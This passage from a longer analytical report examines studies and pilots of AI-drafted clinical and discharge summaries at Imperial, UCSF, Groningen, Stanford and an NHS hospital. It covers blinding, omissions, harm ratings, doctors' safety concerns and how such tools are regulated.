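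The trial started on 30 March 2026 and was due to finish in June, but no results appear to have been published by early December. By then, UNC had committed to the tool. In March, UNC School of Medicine's *UNC Health Launches Evidently AI Powered Chart Summary Tool* (2026) described a phased launch and a plan to offer the tool eventually to all Epic users with access to charts. On 7 May, Evidently announced in a press release on UNC Health's website (2026) that the health system had chosen its tool for hospitals and clinics in the Triangle region after a 12-week pilot with 100 users. UCLA also ran its trial ahead of a planned system-wide launch. Hospitals may have good reasons not to wait for results, but their decisions to buy a tool are little evidence of whether the clinicians who use it trust it.

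## Summaries rated without knowing who wrote them: two studies from Imperial College London

The clinicians at NYU Langone and UCLA knew that an AI had written the summaries they rated, so their ratings reflected their opinions of AI as well as of the text. This could raise or lower a summary's score, depending on whether the rater was enthusiastic or sceptical about AI. Blinded ratings are meant to remove this bias. Researchers mix AI summaries with ones that clinicians wrote, remove anything that identifies the author, and ask other clinicians to score them all. If the raters can't tell which is which, their feelings about AI affect both kinds equally, and any difference in the scores comes from the text or from chance.

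Even a perfectly blinded rating is limited evidence of trust, because clinicians who find a text acceptable might still refuse to rely on it once they learn that a machine wrote it. Hiding the author also doesn't help raters spot errors if they haven't seen the patient's record.

Two studies from Imperial College London compared AI summaries with doctors' own, using raters who didn't know who had written them, and got opposite results. In one, GPs' summaries scored slightly higher than GPT-4's. In the other, hospital doctors approved far more of an AI's discharge summaries than of their colleagues'.

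### Seventy invented GP records

Shemtob and colleagues used invented patients to protect confidentiality. Seven GPs wrote ten records each, working from profiles that matched the ages and illnesses of patients in England, and left in their spelling mistakes for realism. Each record had ten consultations spread over at least two years. GPT-4 and a GP who had not written the record each summarised it from the same instructions. Three other GPs rated both summaries alongside the record, giving 420 ratings of 140 summaries. GPT-4 wrote its summaries between November 2023 and January 2024, so its scores don't show what current models can do.

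| | GPs' summaries | GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overall rating, out of 10 | 7.39 | 7.00 |
| Raters agreed that it included relevant information | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Raters agreed that it had no superfluous information | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| Raters agreed that the wording was suitable for a patient | 53.3% | 68.6% |
| Instances of wrong information that raters reported | 12 | 11 |

The difference in overall ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but small. Two raters scoring the same GP-written summary differed by 2.04 points on average, about five times the gap between the GPs and GPT-4. Raters agreed more about GPT-4's summaries, differing by 1.38 points on average. GPT-4 had the higher average rating for 25 of the 70 records.

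The raters judged that GPT-4 left out less of the important information than the GPs did but included far more that was superfluous. Both findings may have the same cause, since a model that cannot reliably identify what matters to a GP can avoid omissions by mentioning a little of everything.

GPT-4's lower overall score is harder to explain, because raters agreed more often that its summaries were easy to understand, useful to other clinicians and acceptable without edits. The padding may have annoyed them enough to outweigh these strengths, or they may have marked the summaries down because they knew who had written them.

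### How the blinding failed

Shemtob and colleagues also asked the raters to guess the author of each summary.

| Actual author | Guessed a clinician | Guessed AI | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 192 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 185 | 9 |

The raters were right 377 times out of 420, or 89.8% of the time. In drug trials, researchers can check their blinding by subtracting the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones. The result is about 0 if people guess at random and 1 if they always know. Here it was close to 1 for both kinds of summary:

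GPs' summaries: (192 − 10) / 210 = 0.87

GPT-4's summaries: (185 − 16) / 210 = 0.80

The design made it easy to guess which summaries GPT-4 had written. Raters received both summaries of a record, so they only had to decide which sounded more like a machine. Each of them rated 60 summaries, which is enough to learn the patterns in GPT-4's writing. All seven co-wrote the paper. They had written summaries to the same instructions and practised together in two workshops, so they may have recognised one another's style.

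A mild prejudice could account for the whole difference in overall ratings. Suppose the raters took *d* points off any summary they believed an AI had written. They believed this of 88.1% of GPT-4's summaries and 4.8% of the GPs'. If the two kinds were equally good, a gap of 0.39 points would require:

*d* = 0.39 / (0.881 − 0.048) = 0.47

That is less than half a point out of ten. The ratings could also have been biased towards the AI, because people writing a paper about a promising tool may want it to do well. Shemtob and colleagues worry more about a bias towards the GPs, and suggest that future studies reformat the summaries in random styles before anyone rates them. It seems safest to treat the overall ratings as a tie. The result on omissions is more reliable, because raters who favoured their colleagues should have leaned towards the opposite answer.

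### Real discharge summaries from five hospitals

*Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, November 2026) used real patients and a much larger sample of 1,294 stays at five London hospitals. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, wrote the discharge summaries for half of the stays, and the researchers used the doctors' original summaries for the other half. According to Imperial College London, 12 doctors who routinely write discharge summaries then judged whether each summary was fit to sign, without knowing which ones the AI had written.

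*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the raters compared 645 AI summaries and 649 by doctors with the full records. They judged the account of the hospital stay separately from the plan, which lists what the patient and the next doctor must do.

| | AI summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor or no edits | 92% | 70% |
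| Harm score of 3 or more, account of the stay | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Harm score of 3 or more, plan | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The raters would therefore have rejected or substantially changed 30% of the summaries that doctors had written for real patients, compared with 8% of the AI's. They also favoured the AI's summaries on accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone, by 19 to 29 percentage points.

This study's blinding was probably better than the GP study's, because each stay had only one summary, so raters had no pair to compare. But the 12 doctors shared 1,294 summaries, more than 100 each, and some could have learned to tell the two kinds apart. A summary written by a doctor at the end of a busy shift may well contain typing errors and local abbreviations that an AI's does not. Still, prejudice could explain the result only if it were strong and favoured the AI. Doctors who spend hours on discharge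 summaries have a reason to welcome a tool that drafts them, but that alone probably didn't produce a gap of 22 points.

An earlier, smaller study by the same team is easy to confuse with this one. Imperial's web page lists JMIR AI as the journal for the larger study, but JMIR AI published the smaller one. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) describe developing the tool with GPT-4 on 52 hospital stays, nine of which they held back for a final test. Four resident doctors, who were among those who had helped write the prompt, accepted eight of the nine test summaries (89%). With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from 57% to 98%.

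The smaller study is more useful for understanding the sign-off question, "would you be willing to sign your name to it?" At first, the doctors could only answer yes or no. When the team revised the prompt, it also added the answer "yes, with minor changes".

| | First prompt (43 summaries) | Revised prompt (39 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 53% | 54% |
| Yes, with minor changes | not offered | 28% |
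| No | 47% | 18% |

Refusals fell sharply, but the share of summaries that doctors would sign as written hardly changed. The new answer option may have reduced refusals more than the new prompt. The 92% in the larger study also combines summaries that needed no changes with those that needed minor ones, so a hospital could have sent out a smaller share unedited.

### The noninferiority test

Goldsmith and colleagues tested whether the AI summaries were noninferior to the doctors', meaning no more than slightly worse. This is a sensible aim for a tool that saves time, since a hospital might accept a small loss of quality in return. The researchers choose the largest loss they would tolerate, called the margin, before they see any results. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two approval rates. The AI passes if:

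lower limit of (AI rate − doctors' rate) > −margin

Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and raters approve 68% of AI summaries and 70% of doctors'. If the interval for the difference runs from −7 to +3, the AI passes, although it may well be a little worse. If a smaller study finds the same two rates with an interval from −14 to +10, the AI fails, because a loss of more than 10 points is still plausible.

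In London, the difference was 22.2 points in the AI's favour. A simple calculation from the approval rates and the number of summaries gives a 95% interval of about 18 to 26 points. This is too narrow because it treats every rating as independent, when each doctor rated many summaries. An interval twice as wide would still run from about 14 to 30 points. The AI would therefore have passed with any margin, and the result supports the stronger conclusion that these raters found its summaries better.

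### What the harm scores measure

The raters also scored how much harm the missing or incorrect information in each summary could do, with higher scores for greater potential harm. Yesil describes scores of 3 or more as "high-harm" but doesn't give the wording for each score. The scores are predictions by doctors reading old records, not reports of harm from clinicians using a drafting tool in live care.

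More than half of the doctors' plans scored 3 or more. How alarming that is depends on whether a 3 means serious danger or a possible inconvenience. The comparison between AI and doctors is easier to interpret than either figure alone, because the same raters used the same scale for both.

The raters approved 92% of the AI summaries, but 26.2% of them had a harm score of 3 or more for the account of the stay. Since the raters turned down only 8%, at least 18% of the AI summaries must have had both a high harm score and the rater's approval. By the same calculation, so did at least 15% of the doctors' summaries.

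A rater could reasonably call a missing blood thinner a minor edit, because adding it might take ten seconds, even though leaving it out could be dangerous. But the rater had compared the summary with the record and knew what to add. A doctor who signs a draft without checking it would send it out with the drug still missing. Imperial College London warns that the AI summaries sometimes contained incorrect information and that clinicians have to review them.

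### More errors, similar ratings in San Francisco

At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), summaries by AI and by doctors received similar ratings. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) covers 100 randomly chosen stays of three to six days. NEJM Clinician identifies the model as GPT-4 and the human authors as hospitalists, doctors who specialise in inpatient care. Twenty-two senior doctors rated the narrative part of the summaries without knowing who wrote them, and each summary received two reviews.

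| | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Errors per summary | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Average harm score of an error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Average harm score of a whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

GPT-4's summaries had 60% more errors (inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations combined), but the difference in overall quality was not statistically significant. The same reviewers who found the extra errors rated the summaries about as highly, apparently because GPT-4 wrote more concisely and coherently. Overall ratings are therefore a poor way to judge how many errors a summary contains.

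On average, GPT-4's errors and the physicians' were equally harmful. GPT-4's summaries as a whole got higher harm scores, presumably because they had more errors. Six of GPT-4's errors and five of the physicians' reached a score of 4, which means potential for permanent harm. Only one whole summary, written by GPT-4, reached that score. The London scores are on a different scale, so they cannot be compared with these.

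### Equal scores but less trust in Groningen

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, the Dutch study at a university hospital in Groningen, is the only one of these comparisons that included a direct question about trust. Two clinicians from a pool of eight read each of the 292 pairs and answered "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?"

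| | Summaries by GPT-4o, in Epic's software | Summaries by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers trusted it | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One reviewer trusted it | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Neither trusted it | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

Yet both kinds of summary had a median quality score of 14 out of 15, with up to five points each for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The AI's median was half a point lower for completeness and half a point higher for conciseness, so its brevity made up for its gaps in the total. A doctor relying on a discharge summary probably minds a gap more than a few extra sentences. In the 20 AI summaries with the lowest completeness scores, the most common gaps were the course of the illness (10 summaries) and the management plan (9).

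The Groningen researchers suggest that trust may also have been lower because raters recognised the AI's style. Length alone would often have identified the writer, since the AI's summaries ran from 68 to 176 words, while the physicians' averaged 204 and ran to 966. In earlier work by the same group, however, clinicians usually recognised AI summaries and trusted them about as much as physicians' summaries, so the gaps are the more likely explanation.

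The raters reported no hallucinations and gave both authors a median correctness score of 5 out of 5. But the raters had no access to the patients' records, so they could only have noticed a false statement if it was implausible or contradicted something else in the text. The automated check at seven American hospitals, which did use the records, flagged many hallucinations in Epic's inpatient summaries. The Imperial researchers point out that GPs also read discharge summaries without seeing the hospital's notes. That is a good argument for measuring trust this way, but the correctness scores still don't measure accuracy.

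### A surgeon against ChatGPT

In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (Camathias, Papp and colleagues, 2026), three orthopaedic specialists gave the human summaries an average of 5.2 out of 6 and ChatGPT's 4.5. All three preferred the human versions overall. The largest gap was in the description of accidents, with averages of 5.6 for the human summaries and 4.7 for ChatGPT's. The two scored the same on writing style.

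The task, however, was the kind an AI scribe does, summarizing recordings of 20 young patients' first consultations about knee problems at a Swiss practice. The specialists listened to each recording before rating the summaries. ChatGPT worked from an automatic transcript that had turned Swiss German into standard German, and any transcription errors could have carried over into its summaries. The transcript also left out gestures, such as a patient pointing to the sore part of the knee.

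One surgeon, who had treated the patients, wrote all the human summaries. He had more than 25 years' experience, dictated his summaries straight after each consultation and was the first author of the paper. He later classified the errors in ChatGPT's poorly rated summaries. The paper describes him as blinded during this work, but he would surely recognise the 20 summaries he had dictated. His error counts, which include invented information in 7 of 60 evaluations and missing accident details in 21, are therefore weaker evidence than the specialists' scores.

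### Why the results differ

| Study | Model | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shemtob and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPs writing for the study | GPs slightly ahead |
| Goldsmith and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Doctors' original discharge summaries | AI far ahead |
| San Francisco | GPT-4 | Hospitalists' original narratives | Level overall, more errors from AI |
| Groningen | GPT-4o | Physicians' finalised letters | Level overall, physicians more trusted |
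| Camathias and colleagues | GPT-4o | One experienced surgeon | Surgeon ahead |

The choice of model matters when everything else stays the same. When Williams and colleagues also had the older GPT-3.5 summarise their 100 emergency visits, 10% of its summaries were free of errors, compared with 33% of GPT-4's. But differences between models can't explain the results in the table, because GPT-4o mini, a cut-down version of GPT-4o, did best against doctors.

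The prompt is a more plausible explanation. Before writing their prompt, Carenzo and colleagues watched resident doctors prepare discharge summaries to learn which documents they opened and in what order. They left out notes the doctors considered less useful, including some nursing notes. They followed national guidelines for the layout and gave the model four good summaries as examples. They also had to adjust a content filter that was blocking records with violent language. Yesil reports that clinicians also helped design the prompt for the larger study.

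The Groningen tool, by contrast, used one Epic prompt for 16 departments. The Swiss prompt was a generic list that included an instruction to "enquire about relevant lifestyle habits", which ChatGPT couldn't do because the consultation was already over. Careful prompting probably helped in London, but these studies don't show by how much.

Short stays may also have helped the AI. The median stay in the London study was three days, so at least half of the patients stayed no longer than the shortest-staying patients in San Francisco. A shorter stay produces fewer notes, which leaves fewer facts to omit. Carenzo and colleagues found no significant link between length of stay and approval, but they had only 48 summaries to test. Short stays are also easier for doctors to summarise, so they could explain why the AI did well in London but not why the doctors did badly.

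Nearly all of the difference between the Groningen and London results is in the ratings of the doctors' summaries. In Groningen, clinicians trusted 91% of the AI summaries and 98% of the physicians', counting each reviewer's answer separately. In London, the approval rates were 92% for the AI summaries and 70% for the physicians'. Approval there meant agreeing to sign a summary after minor edits, which is different from trusting it, so the match between 91% and 92% is partly coincidence.

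Access to the records may account for some of the difference, since only the London raters could see what a summary had left out. But that access would have exposed the AI's omissions as well as the doctors'. The Groningen letters may also have been unusually good, since only 300 of the 1,065 patients discharged that week had a finalised one.

The time doctors had probably matters too. Carenzo and colleagues explain that one clinician often has to write the discharge summary for a patient treated by a whole team, and must search admission notes, ward round entries and test results for the facts. Someone doing this under pressure will miss things that a model with all the notes may pick up.

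The GPs in the study by Shemtob and colleagues had much better conditions. They spent a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds reading, more than 70% of a standard ten-minute appointment, while GPT-4 produced its summary in 16 seconds. Shemtob and colleagues think GPs would write worse summaries in practice, which could put the AI ahead. The Swiss surgeon had just spent about 15 minutes with each patient. AI may do best where the people writing summaries have the least time and know the patient least. Most of the results fit this explanation, but the five studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

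For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a tool, the right comparison is with summaries written on ordinary working days, because those are what the tool would replace. By that standard, the London doctors had good reason to prefer the AI's drafts to their colleagues' summaries. But the GP who receives a summary is concerned with whether it is complete and correct, and about a quarter of the AI's plans had a harm score of 3 or more.

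Imperial designed its tool to produce drafts for clinicians to review before sending, and Groningen now requires clinicians to review and edit its AI drafts. In all five studies, people rated AI text that no doctor had corrected, so the quality of the summaries that reach patients and GPs will also depend on what doctors notice and change.

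## Discharge summaries drafted by AI in live use: Stanford and the English pilot

In live use, the doctor responsible for the patient receives an AI draft of the discharge summary, decides whether to use it, edits it and signs it. Stanford Health Care in California and Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London began working this way in August 2025. Stanford has published results from a small pilot. The London pilot has drawn more public criticism, mainly from doctors who fear its drafts will leave out something important.

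### How Stanford's tool builds a draft

Stanford researchers built their own tool, MedAgentBrief, because nothing comparable was available when they began. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026) describe it in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*. An LLM first drafts the summary from only the doctor's admission note and the last daily progress note. It then goes through the remaining progress notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, the LLM looks for statements that the notes don't support, and the software turns the tags into links to the full notes.

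*Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* shows a summary for a man who came in with bleeding and withdrawal symptoms. It begins with one sentence on the patient and his reason for admission, followed by a short account of the stay and a list of outstanding items, such as pending blood tests. Each medical problem then has its own section. A doctor can check a statement by opening the linked note, which makes fabrications and distortions easier to catch but doesn't help with omissions.

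Before the pilot, Grolleau and colleagues tested the method on the notes of 30 former patients. Senior physicians chose three facts per patient that no good summary should omit, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. GPT-4o included 48% of these facts when it received all the notes in a single prompt, and 65% when it worked step by step. Every model did better step by step, though this took longer and cost more. Omissions were the most common error, but some summaries also contradicted the chosen facts. In one, a patient appeared to be starting the blood thinner apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from a different blood thinner. A later doctor might need to know about the switch, because the earlier drug may have failed.

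### Ten weeks on one ward

The pilot ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital, where 11 hospitalists worked, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). Every night the software used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new drafts and emailed them to the doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them.

Doctors in the Stanford pilot used AI text in 219 of the 384 final discharge summaries (57%). That is a fairer measure of use than the share of all 1,274 drafts that they used (17%), because most drafts were for patients who were staying another night. UCLA's clinicians interacted with only 14.2% of their chart summaries. Stanford's doctors may have taken up the drafts more readily because they had to write a discharge summary for every patient anyway.

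Doctors gave feedback on 100 drafts and rated the harm each could do if it went out unedited.

| Potential for harm | Drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Mild harm, unlikely | 9 |
| Mild harm, likely or extremely likely | 2 |
| Moderate harm, likely | 1 |
| Severe harm or death | 0 |

The Stanford University article puts the number with potential for mild harm at 21, which must be a mistake because the ratings would then add up to 110.

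The draft with the moderate rating concerned a patient who had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had completed nine days of treatment and that the oral antibiotics were preventive, for an unrelated condition. A GP might have assumed the oral antibiotics were for the original infection and stopped them once the patient seemed well. Two independent investigators reviewed the case and decided it posed no risk.

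A sample of 100 is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If 3% of all drafts could cause severe harm, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97^100 = 0.048).

### What the drafts left out

Doctors reported omissions in 25 of the 100 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) gives several reasons for the omissions. Some events happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, and some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes. In other cases the model didn't identify a detail as important. Doctors can routinely add the morning's events and the latest results, but details the model missed are harder to catch because they could be anywhere in the notes.

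TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports, quoting the study, that the drafts tended to leave out plans for stable long-term conditions and doubts about the diagnosis, and underplayed some details they did include. Leaving out a doubt, as when "possible TIA" becomes "TIA", is closer to a distortion than an omission and could well do more harm than leaving out the plan for a stable condition.

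The study concluded that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review and did not alter immediate management decisions". This offers limited reassurance, because doctors could report only the omissions they noticed. When Lin and colleagues searched systematically, they found omissions in nearly every summary.

The earlier test of MedAgentBrief also suggests that 25% is too low. If a draft has a 65% chance of including each of three essential facts, as with GPT-4o, and the three are independent, it has only a 27% chance (0.65³) of including them all. Nearly three-quarters of drafts would then lack at least one. For only a quarter of drafts to lack any of the three, the model would have to include about 91% of essential facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the better models in the earlier test, so part of the improvement is probably real. But doctors in the pilot could report any omission,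 not just one of three chosen facts, which should have made their figure higher.

Doctors may also have known too little about some patients to notice what the drafts left out. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the study's researchers, found the drafts most useful for complicated patients whom she met shortly before they went home. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. She hadn't been fully aware of it and might otherwise have left it out of the discharge summary. But a doctor who learns about the anaemia from the draft would probably not have noticed if the draft had omitted it.

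### Which drafts got feedback

The doctors chose which drafts to comment on. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7%). They may have left some drafts unused because they were bad, and others for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having already written a summary.

How much this matters depends on which drafts received the 12 ratings that mentioned possible harm. The two extreme cases, weighted by the real numbers of used and unused drafts, give these shares of harmless drafts:

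All 12 were unused drafts: (219 × 100% + 165 × 0%) / 384 = 57%

All 12 were used drafts: (219 × 86.4% + 165 × 100%) / 384 = 92%

Neither extreme is likely, but the range is much wider than 88% alone suggests. The calculation also assumes that the drafts doctors commented on were typical of each group. Doctors may have skipped the feedback form on their busiest days, when they also had the least time to spot errors.

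### Less exhaustion, little time saved

Ten of the 11 doctors completed a burnout questionnaire before and after the pilot. Their average score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 (p = 0.03), although two of the ten got worse. As epocrates points out, the average went from above the usual burnout cutoff of 1.33 to below it.

The pilot had no control group, so it can't show that the tool caused the improvement. The ward may have been quieter in October than before the pilot, or doctors who wanted to keep the tool may have given more favourable answers. In the UCLA trial, which did have a control group, chart summaries lowered work exhaustion by 0.24 points, less than half the 0.55-point fall at Stanford. Some of the fall at Stanford probably had other causes, though drafting a document may also relieve doctors more than summarising a chart does.

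The measured time savings were small. Of the seven doctors with earlier data for comparison, five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. Yet more than 65% of the doctors felt the tool saved time, and TechTarget reports that nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. The doctor with the largest measured saving had spent only 10.7 minutes per summary before using the tool.

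The doctors may have overestimated the time they saved, or they may have counted time they no longer spent reading notes. The logs measured time in the discharge summary, so that saving might not appear in them. But if doctors were reading fewer notes, they were also less likely to notice omissions.

The researchers think the tool mainly reduced mental effort, because correcting a draft is less tiring than writing one from scratch. This is plausible, but their measure of mental workload gives it little support. The average score fell from 57.5 to 52.3 out of 100, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.3), and three of the ten doctors reported a heavier workload. The researchers warn that hospitals could cancel out any benefit by giving doctors more patients.

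Doctors kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026 in favor of a similar tool from its record software supplier. The pilot's safety results don't apply to that product, and the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate suppliers' tools.

### The pilot at Chelsea and Westminster

The British government announced the London tool in August 2025 as part of a programme to modernise public services with AI (Digital Health News, *AI-assisted tool on FDP will help write hospital discharge letters*, 2025). The tool runs on the NHS Federated Data Platform, a national data system that uses software from the American company Palantir. It uses commercial LLMs, and an NHS England official named Claude and ChatGPT when he demonstrated it at a trade show, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026).

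According to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), the minutes of an April meeting, the tool drafts the narrative part of the discharge summary, and the doctor reviews and edits it with the notes to hand. Doctors still write some parts themselves, including the explanation of medication changes and the advice on what to do if the patient gets worse. This limit is sensible because medication errors are among the most dangerous mistakes a discharge summary can contain.

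At the same meeting, the hospital's team reported time savings of 30% to 40% and significantly better summaries than under current practice. They had audited summaries after discharge for each version of the tool and found no safety problems. The minutes don't give the number of patients or the method used to measure quality, so these results are hard to compare with Stanford's. The claimed time savings are larger than any at Stanford, where the biggest measured drop was 27%, from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes.

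### The doctors' warning and the replies

The BMJ published *Doctors raise safety concerns over Palantir linked AI tool in hospitals* (2026) on 18 February. Six days later, *AI discharge summaries could lose critical patient data, doctors warn* (2026) reported senior doctors' concern that the tool could lose clinically relevant information and so endanger patients.

The warning seems to go back to a meeting five months earlier. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025) records a September demonstration of the tool to a panel of outside organisations, including the Royal College of GPs (RCGP) and the British Medical Association (BMA). Panel members raised the "risk of loss of clinically relevant information", almost the same words as in the February report. So the doctors were apparently reacting to the demonstration, not to a faulty discharge summary. Their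 concern was still reasonable, because omissions are the most common serious fault in most studies of AI summaries.

*Why Palantir's role in the NHS terrifies my patients* (Butt, 2026) originally supported its criticism of the tool with a study that had found potentially harmful errors in AI discharge summaries. The publisher removed the reference in July because the study concerned a different tool.

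In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the RCGP called for an independent evaluation, published in full, showing that the tool is at least as safe as the current process, including in high-pressure settings. The BMA said it had received assurances that a human would sign off every summary, but remained worried about the speed of the rollout. The BMA also wants AI-written records to be clearly labelled and patients to give explicit consent. In April, its representative questioned whether general-purpose LLMs were suitable for this work at all.

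Some objections were about privacy. In the October minutes of NHS England's *Federated Data Platform Check and Challenge Group* (2025), panel members doubted whether patients would expect the hospital to use their records to develop and test software. If patients wouldn't expect this, the hospital can't easily assume they consent. The tool's data protection assessment was still unfinished in April 2026, eight months after doctors had started using the tool. NHS England said it could not finalise the assessment until the tool reached "pilot stage", although the hospital and the press had been calling it a pilot since the previous summer.

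Ministers had promoted the tool before the warning, mostly as a way to save time. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, called it "potentially transformational" in 2025. In September the developers replied to the panel that doctors remained in charge and that several validation steps reduced the risk of losing information. In April the hospital's team added that clinicians had led the project from the beginning and that the tool drafts text but doesn't make clinical decisions.

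The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was more supportive. Its representative argued that doctors' use of unapproved AI tools was a greater risk than a tool under NHS control. The RCP's survey partly supports this, since most of those who answered the question were using ChatGPT or Copilot in this way. But the argument is mainly about data security, which doesn't make a tool any less likely to leave out a missed appointment.

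A representative of the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patient information, raised the concern that doctors might check drafts less carefully as they got used to them. The developers acknowledged the risk and plan to audit samples over time and add controls when review times or editing patterns look unsafe. This should catch doctors who sign every draft within ten seconds, but is less likely to catch those who spend five minutes editing the wording without opening the notes.

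### Who answers for an error

NHS England says doctors remain fully responsible for the discharge summary. The Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland, which advises and indemnifies doctors, agrees. It warns in *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) that if an AI draft omits a key detail, the clinician whose name is on the record will be accountable. The union also surveyed 1,175 doctors. Among those who thought digital care could harm their practice, 74% cited inaccurate AI advice as a concern.

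The tool saves doctors time only if they do less work than before, but to be safe from blame they must check thoroughly enough to find what it missed. NHS England also has responsibilities as the tool's manufacturer. EMJ reports that the tool is the first AI medical device NHS England has made.

The tool therefore counts as a medical device, but in Class I, the lowest-risk class. Manufacturers generally assess Class I devices themselves, whereas an outside body has to assess those in Class 2a. NHS England told the panel in April that its own regulatory team had confirmed the classification in January 2025 and that it had discussed it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. In September 2025, however, the developers had told the panel that classification was still under discussion with the MHRA.

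A tool may belong in Class 2a if clinicians rely on its output to make decisions about care. Supporters of Class I can point out that the London tool produces only a draft, and that the doctor who signs it makes the decisions. But GPs rely on discharge summaries when deciding on treatment. Class I is easier to defend if reviewing doctors catch nearly all the errors, and there is evidence that reviewers miss errors. If they miss many, the AI's text is informing care, whatever the tool's official purpose.

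The rules may change. MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) describes an independent commission, hosted by the agency, that is advising on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The commission was due to publish its recommendations by summer 2026.

### A false diagnosis that a reviewer had spotted

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-20s received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, a Fortune report, Nolan (2025) traced the invitation to an AI summary in the man's GP record. Fortune reviewed the records itself. The summary came from Annie, an Anima Health tool that helps GP practices process incoming documents. Annie has no connection with the Chelsea and Westminster pilot.

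The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The AI summary from around that time didn't mention it and instead described chest pain and breathlessness, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". That looks like placeholder text, so perhaps the model filled in a sample document instead of summarising the real one, but Anima Health didn't answer Fortune's questions.

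The mistakes were obvious. Matthew Noble, speaking for the NHS, said a staff reviewer noticed them and began correcting them, but was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The false diagnosis entered the record and presumably led to the screening invitation. A nurse finally questioned the diagnosis when the man came in for a routine blood test.

Noble called it a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker told Fortune that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions are fair, but the second is more useful for preventing a repeat. The reviewer was already sceptical enough that advice to trust AI less would not have helped, but software that discarded the original summary once someone had started correcting it might have prevented the error.

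The patient was also lucky that the error led to an invitation he could recognise as wrong. The watchdog Healthwatch England has warned that patients are often the ones who notice AI scribes' mistakes, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. In one case, a scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had nerve damage that the test had ruled out. Patients are much less likely to notice an omission, because someone who never receives an appointment letter may not know that one was due.

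Annie handles discharge letters after they arrive, while the London hospital is automating how they are drafted. A GP practice could use one AI tool to summarise a discharge letter that another had drafted, and the summarising tool could not restore a fact that the hospital's draft had left out.

### How far Stanford's results answer the doctors

The Stanford pilot supports the British doctors' prediction that information would go missing. At least a quarter of the drafts with feedback had an omission, even though the tool checked every progress note in turn. The pilot also gives some reassurance about harm, because the doctors who rated the drafts considered 88 of the 100 harmless even without editing, and most of the omissions they described sound minor. These doctors were treating the patients, so they often knew things that an outside reviewer would have had to look up.

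The reassurance applies best to wards like Stanford's, where patients were less seriously ill than average and fully qualified hospitalists did all the work. The RCGP asked specifically about high-pressure settings, where a junior doctor might have six summaries to finish before the end of a shift. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether doctors grow careless, as the National Data Guardian's office fears. The London tool uses different models and leaves some sections to the doctor, so its drafts could be safer or less safe than Stanford's.

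The pilot didn't compare the AI-assisted summaries with ones that doctors wrote alone, so it can't show that they are "at least as safe", which is the RCGP's test. The blinded comparison at Imperial's hospitals comes closer to testing this and favoured the AI, but the doctors there rated unedited drafts from a different tool.

Stanford also didn't ask the doctors who received the summaries what they thought of them. If the hospital doctor misses an omission, it may come to light only weeks later, when a GP can't find a test result or treatment plan, so ratings from the day of discharge can't capture it.

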